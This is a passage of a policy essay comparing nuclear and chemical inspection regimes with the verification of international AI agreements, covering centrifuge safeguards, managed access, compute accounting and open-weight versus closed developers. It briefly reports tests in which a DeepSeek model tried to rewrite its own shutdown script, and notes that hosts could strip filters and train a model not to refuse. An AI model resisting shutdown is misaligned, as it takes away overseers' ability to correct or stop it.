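The project finished on 4 February 1983. Its members chose "limited-frequency unannounced access", in which inspectors occasionally enter the halls at times the operator can't predict, and carry out other checks outside. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, called this the best solution for commercial plants. The six countries agreed to apply it to their own plants, including those in Britain and the United States, which already had nuclear weapons and so weren't obliged by the treaty to accept inspections. They agreed even though Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activity at all.

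### What happens inside the hall

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how the visits work. The IAEA typically makes 4 to 14 a year at each plant, and inspectors expect to be in the hall within two hours of asking. They look for rearranged pipes and for equipment that could secretly add or remove uranium. They compare what they see with an album of reference photographs, which is kept at the plant in a container sealed by both the agency and the national authorities.

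Inspectors also measure the gas through the pipe walls. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*, the project wanted a "go/no-go" test of whether the uranium was enriched to below 20%. A reading of "below 20%" discloses less about the plant's performance than an exact figure would. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and have a laboratory look for traces of highly enriched uranium. The agency's rules allow it to take gas samples in the hall, but operators seldom agree to this.

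Durst and colleagues stress that inspectors don't need to know the internal design of the rotors, bearings or casings. To check compliance, inspectors need to know where the pipes lead and what is in them. The guide advises designers to run pipes where inspectors can follow them, and to label or colour-code them. A plant designed this way reveals less, because inspectors can answer their questions without searching the rest of it.

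Occasional visits can miss violations. The IAEA's goal is to detect within a month if someone makes and diverts highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. If visits came at random times, 14 a year would give a 69% chance of at least one in any given month, and four a year only 28%. Traces on surfaces improve the odds of detection because they can remain after an operator has put the pipes back. Some risk of missing a violation remained because inspectors were allowed in so rarely.

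Better instruments have brought back the secrecy problem. The IAEA now has a laser scanner that can map a plant in three dimensions and reveal small changes to the pipes, picking up much more than an inspector with photographs would have noticed. Durst and colleagues note that its images also capture intricate design details, so the agency has to control the scans carefully.

### Managed access in nuclear plants

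After discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, governments wanted the IAEA to search more widely for undeclared activity. In 1997 the agency adopted the Model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Countries that accept it describe every building on a nuclear site, along with nuclear research and manufacturing elsewhere. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site.

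The protocol requires a country to give the IAEA its general plans for nuclear fuel production and related research for the next ten years. An AI developer's compute schedule covers a much shorter period, but it would be more useful to a competitor because the dates are close and the projects are specific. The country reports uranium mine production as a national total and gives the figure for a single mine only if the IAEA asks. An AI agreement could treat a developer's data centres the same way.

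Article 7 lets a country request managed access to protect commercial secrets, or information that could help someone else build a weapon. These arrangements can't stop inspectors from doing what they must to give "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared activity. The country and the inspectors have to work out what can be shielded at each site. Durst and colleagues tell operators to say in advance what they want to shield and why, and warn that inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion if a plant hides too much.

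A US government team must accompany inspectors on every inspection under the protocol in the United States, according to *Scope and conduct of complementary access* in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations. A company that asks the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to protect a document must identify the sensitive part and give its reasons. The commission then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA.

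An AI agreement would also need a rule for refusals, because a developer could claim almost any file was a trade secret. Baker and colleagues suggest making refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what a developer was hiding. That would be fair only if managed access gave an honest developer a practical way to comply.

### The protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and factories, and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, and governments never agreed on a protocol. He told the other delegations that the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk and do little to expose cheats.

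The draft's confidentiality rules closely followed those of the chemical convention, which the American chemical industry had helped shape and had supported. The American pharmaceutical industry was much more hostile to routine visits, plausibly in part because a company's most valuable possession may be a microbe that produces a drug unusually well. An inspector could carry off a few cells on a swab, and a competitor could grow more from them. The company might never notice the theft, because it would still have its own culture.

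Measuring quantities is also a poor way to detect cheating in biology. A cheater can grow a large stock of a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample, so even careful accounting that misses only a gram proves little. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article comparing arms control with AI, points out that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors would have to understand what a company was doing with its equipment, which is the information the company wants to hide.

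Practice inspections were more encouraging than the industry's reaction. During the 1990s, Britain and several other countries held trial inspections at vaccine and pharmaceutical plants, and generally reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. But the participants were cooperating, so the trials provided little evidence of how managed access would work with inspectors who wanted to steal something or companies that wanted to cheat.

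Industrial secrecy helped cause the failure, but probably wouldn't have been enough by itself. Daley also lists disputes over biodefence and export controls. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, and these gave the government its own reason to keep visitors out. Mahley also said that changes to the text couldn't rescue it. A government that objected only to the industrial visits could have tried to negotiate narrower ones.

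Secrecy did harm the draft in another way, because negotiators had already weakened the visits, partly to reassure companies, and this made it easier to argue that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats. Daley expects the same with AI. Fear of spying would reduce access, which would leave more doubt, and opponents would use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks or reject the agreement.

### Leaks from inspectors and from staff

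The most damaging known leak of centrifuge secrets came from an employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch company that supplied the Almelo project in the early 1970s. He copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them to make weapons material. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan copied the designs years before the Hexapartite project opened centrifuge halls to inspectors. Like Linwei Ding at Google, he had an employee's everyday access.

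In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi military communications. This spying targeted a government, but a company in a rival country could reasonably expect to be spied on in the same way if its technology were important enough.

There is no equally well-known case of an OPCW or IAEA inspector selling a company's process. That is mildly reassuring, although a successful theft might never become public.

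### Does the same division work for AI?

The chemical and nuclear systems mostly worked by separating how much from how. The table matches their methods to the nearest equivalents for AI.

| Chemical or nuclear method | Nearest equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Production declared in ranges | Training compute declared in bands | A compute limit may fall inside the band |
| Uranium measured around a secret step | Chip time compared with declared jobs | Chip time can be measured, but doesn't show what the developer trained |
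| Analyser that displays only listed chemicals | Guarded cluster that reports a verdict | The cluster has to run the developer's own code |
| Surprise visits to the centrifuge hall | Random re-execution of recorded work | Nobody can see a change in software by walking past it |
| Photo albums sealed at the plant | Checkpoints stored at the developer's site | Protects files but not ideas that someone has already seen |

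Uranium accounting works because removing material leaves less behind. Copying a model's weights, by contrast, leaves the original file and its fingerprint unchanged, so no inventory will show a loss. A developer therefore can't rely on an audit to reveal that an inspector stole a model, and a verifier can't rule out secret copies by confirming that the declared one is where it should be.

Watching the exits is also harder for AI than for missiles. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. A missile has to leave by road or rail, while model weights can be sent through a cable or carried out on a drive in someone's pocket.

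Chip time is more like uranium, because a chip running one job can't run another at the same time. In the earlier example, 50,000 chips over 100 days provide 5 million chip-days. If the declared jobs and confirmed idle time account for only 4.6 million, the developer has to explain the other 400,000. At 35% utilisation, those chip-days could have performed 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The nuclear approach therefore works much better for limiting compute than for controlling finished models.

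A larger difficulty is that compliance may depend on the process itself. A centrifuge inspector can measure the uranium gas without examining the rotor because the rule concerns only the uranium. Similarly, an inspector can check a rule about an AI model's score on a weapons test without seeing how the model was trained. But if a developer promises to remove dangerous material from its training data, the evidence is in the training process, so hiding that process from inspectors would also hide any violation.

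Verifying even a compute limit can involve the training recipe when counting chips isn't enough. Daley argues that inspectors' promises to ignore what they see don't adequately protect AI secrets. He wants checks that separate the compliance result from all other information and let the developer verify what inspectors collected and kept. The OPCW's blinded analyser does something similar for chemistry, but he considers it unproven that anyone can do the same for AI against a determined state.

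The political setting was also easier for centrifuges than it is for AI. All six countries in the Hexapartite project already had the technology, so each had less to learn from the others' plants, and they shared an interest in keeping it from everyone else. The United States and China would each gain from the other's AI secrets, and they trust each other less than those allies did. The IAEA and OPCW rules show that rivals can accept inspectors from a common organisation, but a small group of allies reached the hardest compromise over commercial technology.

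Staffing an AI inspectorate would also be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. The OPCW also limits employment to seven years. With the same limit, an AI inspectorate would regularly send people who had seen developers' secrets into a job market where other developers paid the most. A five-year secrecy agreement would outlast the value of most AI secrets, but a former inspector could use a remembered training method at a new company, and no one could prove where it came from.

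## Does exposure differ for closed, open-weight and state-backed developers?

A closed developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could lose all six secrets in an inspection, and inspectors might also learn what its unreleased models can do. An open-weight developer has already published its weights and architecture. If a developer works closely with a government, some of its secrets may also be state secrets, and officials may decide what inspectors see.

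### What Moonshot and DeepSeek publish

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, as a paid service on 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, released in July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* mentions "substantially larger post-training compute", so rivals can learn where the company concentrated its effort but not how much compute it used.

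Moonshot's model card for K3 describes the architecture in detail, including its 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Moonshot also published a 47-page technical report and six packages of engineering software, according to an outside inventory, *Kimi K3 — Research Notes* (2026). The packages include code for spreading a mixture-of-experts model across many chips, and the platform that ran Moonshot's reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot described how it collected its training data but didn't release the datasets, so outsiders can't reproduce the model from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out.

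Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that K3's predecessor had trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, but NVIDIA (2026), which hosts K3 for customers, lists the amount of K3's training text as undisclosed, along with how Moonshot collected and labelled it. Withholding the number protects little, because outsiders can roughly estimate it from K2, which trained on 484 tokens for each of its 32 billion active parameters. At the same ratio, K3 would have trained on about 50 trillion tokens, using 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If K3's ratio was half of K2's, both totals would be half as large.

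Moonshot did volunteer one fact about K3.1 Pro's data mixture. It removed material on cyberattacks, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). K3 had scored 33%.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek releases the weights and code under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and resell them with very few conditions. It trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, with extra emphasis on multilingual text and scientific papers, but named no datasets or licensed sources, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

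Anyone can use those figures to estimate V4-Pro's pretraining compute as 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 operations. That is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the formula's likely error is much larger than 3%, and the estimate leaves out post-training. So even a developer that publishes a great deal may have to submit its training records if its total compute is close to a limit.

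The most open projects publish everything. For example, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with the weights, data, training code, intermediate checkpoints and logs. The largest model has 32 billion parameters and took roughly 10^24 operations to train, less than a hundredth of the compute in the earlier example.

| Secret | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Olmo 3 |
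|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, under Moonshot's own licence | Public, under the MIT licence | Public |
| Data mixture | Collection methods described; datasets withheld | Token count and broad emphasis; no named sources | Public, with the data |
| Architecture | Public | Public | Public |
| Hyperparameters and training methods | Training stages described in a long report | Stages of post-training described | Public |
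| Training code | Several important parts public | Some code public | Public |
| Compute schedule | Extra post-training mentioned | Release dates; compute total can be estimated | Logs public after training |

An inspector could repeat parts of Olmo 3's training on any suitable computer, without a guarded room, because the files contain no secrets. The institute's future plans would still be private, and the published records couldn't prove that it hadn't done another training run elsewhere.

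What Moonshot and DeepSeek withhold is some evidence of what they value. Neither releases its data, which fits the high ranking of the data mixture, although listing sources could also expose a company to copyright suits. Moonshot's software releases fit less well with ranking training code first. Perhaps the code for running large jobs is worth less to a rival than it seems, and most of the value is in the data filters and reinforcement learning tasks.

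Or Moonshot may expect to gain from publishing. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces several of K3's components to methods that DeepSeek had published, including a way of compressing the attention mechanism. Moonshot improved on DeepSeek's method for balancing work across parts of the network, and used K3 to cut the running time of one of DeepSeek's core operations by 55%. DeepSeek can now adopt both improvements. A company that depends on this exchange has less to fear if an inspector learns its architecture than a company that has never published its architecture.

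### Developers that switch

The terms "closed" and "open-weight" describe models better than companies. Alibaba became known in AI for its open-weight Qwen models, but it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). OpenAI kept its best models closed but released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

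ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy, published by DeepSeek on 3 December 2026, that requires one approval before a model is used on the company's own servers and another before its weights are released. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy restricts the release of weights in some circumstances. The models a verifier would most want to test, DeepSeek's most capable ones, are therefore the most likely to stay closed.

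Open-weight models are also secret until their weights are released. K3.1 Pro's weights stayed private while Moonshot tested the model and for 12 days after customers could first use it. An agreement should therefore protect a model's weights as it would a closed developer's until the day of release. It would also have to define openness item by item, because developers apply the phrase "open source" to anything from a file of weights to a complete project like Olmo. The label covers some very capable models, including the largest in the *K2-Horizon* (2026) family, which ranked first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agentic tests when it came out.

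### When a company's secrets are also the state's

Government support doesn't always make a developer more secretive. South Korea's government sponsored A.X K2, a model with 688 billion parameters, as part of a programme to develop AI domestically. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the architecture and the pretraining plan, which was about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips. If each chip could perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second, like those in the earlier example, the run used at most 6.2 × 10^24 operations. A government that wants local companies to build on a national model has good reason to publish such details.

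Governments become more protective when they see a model as a strategic asset. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to giving foreigners access through a website, app or API. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

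Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, call the alarmed reaction overblown because open-source technology would get automatic approval. They mention a suggestion that the ministry may mainly want to stop foreign buyers from acquiring Chinese start-ups. But they note that many analysts take the draft seriously because Beijing could later use the same system to regulate its AI industry.

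The exemption would leave Moonshot free to show inspectors its published weights and architecture. But a check of its training records would also use its data mixture and unpublished training code. If officials decided that these were restricted technologies, Moonshot would need the ministry's permission to cooperate. The location of the check might also matter. Harack suggests a neutral data centre abroad as one option, but sending a restricted model there looks a lot like deploying it overseas. Using a guarded cluster at Moonshot's own site might avoid the problem.

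The American order that took two of Anthropic's models out of public use in June required a licence before any foreign person could have access, even inside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A foreign inspector in Anthropic's office would therefore have needed a licence to ask either model a question. An agreement would have to state that an authorised inspection isn't an export, and each country would have to change its own law to match.

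American companies also do classified work. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Gov, models for agencies that handle classified information. If an intelligence agency supplied secret examples for training such a model, the weights could be both Anthropic's trade secret and a state secret. Anthropic might then have no right to let an inspector's machine process the weights, however well the machine protected them.

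One way around this is to separate the chips that do classified work and count them. Suppose a developer set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 chips in the earlier example for the whole 100 days. At full speed they could perform 4.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to hide a training run above 10^25 but not one above 5 × 10^26. A government that wanted a lower limit would have to accept fewer chips for classified work, and inspectors would have to confirm that those chips had no fast connection to the rest. This method also doesn't check what a classified model can do.

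A state may want more secrecy than the company does, or less. A developer under suspicion might want inspectors to look at everything and clear its name, but its government could refuse. The White House's brief attempt to keep new American models from Britain's testers shows how easily that could happen. A government might also want an agreement badly enough to make a company expose files it would rather protect. Chemical inspections already work this way, since the inspected country, not the company, negotiates the limits on access. A company forced to expose its files would want a right to compensation, like the one Congress gave American chemical firms.

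### Whether equal rules have equal effects

If counting chips isn't enough to check a compute limit, a machine must process training records, and an open-weight developer's records contain fewer secrets than a closed developer's. But the remaining secrets matter more to it. Moonshot's rivals, for example, can already download its weights and read about its architecture, so any advantage it still has depends largely on its data and unpublished code. A leak of its data mixture might hurt Moonshot more than a similar leak would hurt a closed developer, whose rivals would still lack the weights.

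Inspection also has fixed costs. If the equipment and staff cost each developer $5 million a year, that would be 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 but 3.5% of what MiniMax spent in its most recent reported year. An agreement could spare small developers much of this cost by letting them rely on chip counts.

Open-weight developers have a clear advantage when the claim concerns capability. Once the weights are public, inspectors can test the model on their own machines for as long as they like, fine-tune it and examine its activations, without negotiating access or trusting the developer's servers. For K3.1 Pro, they could check the score of 81% and then measure how little further training it takes to restore the hacking skills that Moonshot tried to remove. Anyone can calculate the published file's fingerprint, so there is no doubt about which model the inspectors tested.

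The advantage disappears for claims about deployment. Moonshot can show that its own servers run an approved version of K3.1 Pro with the required safeguards, but it can't control anyone else's. Another host could remove the filters and train the model not to refuse, without giving any sign of it. Checking for the approved fingerprint wouldn't help much, because even a harmless adjustment changes the fingerprint.

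Provider-run filters can considerably change how a model behaves. ChinaTechNews reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. A rule requiring such safeguards wherever a model runs would effectively ban open-weight releases. Some people would welcome a ban, but negotiators should debate it openly rather than introduce it through a rule on filters.

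The duty could instead fall on whoever operates the chips. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, a cloud company serving K3.1 Pro to millions of people would already have to declare it, even though it didn't train the model. Small hosts wouldn't have to, because the scheme aims to catch uses of thousands of chips. NVIDIA lists eight of its GB300 chips as the hardware it used to test K3, so a thousand independent hosts with eight chips each could together run the model at scale without any of them having to declare it.

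Models derived from open models are even harder to track. The US Department of Homeland Security has restricted DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal procurement, but Brand and Lambert found it unclear how the order would apply to models that other companies had fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on their answers. A verifier enforcing a list of approved models would face the same question repeatedly.

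### The American exemption for open models

The US government's unpublished framework for reviewing models before release exempts open models, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, for open-weight models made by American companies.

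The White House hasn't published its reasons either, but the reporting suggests two. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote that open models didn't yet match the most advanced American ones, and that the administration wanted to reduce security risks without losing the technology race to China through heavy regulation. A week before officials finished the framework, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in which 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Because the letter was addressed to Congress, it doesn't show why the White House acted.

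There is also a practical argument for the exemption. Anyone can test an open model after release, so the government has less need for special access beforehand. A voluntary American review wouldn't have covered K3.1 Pro, and delaying American open models while Chinese ones remained available might do little for security.

The main objection is that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam stresses. If the government finds a dangerous ability a week after launch, a developer can switch off a closed model but can't recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones. The argument that open-weight models are less capable is also temporary, because they trail the leading models by only months.

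The White House previewed the framework for selected companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the government to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. Developers will find it hard to rely on an exemption they can't read. For instance, a company that planned to sell access for two months and then publish the weights wouldn't know whether it qualified.

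A treaty that copied the exemption would have a serious loophole, because a developer could train a forbidden model and escape the rules by publishing its weights. The exemption is also less necessary in a treaty, which could cover Chinese and American developers alike and so avoid holding back only one side. And a company that plans to publish its weights in a few weeks gives up very little by letting them be tested in a guarded cluster first.
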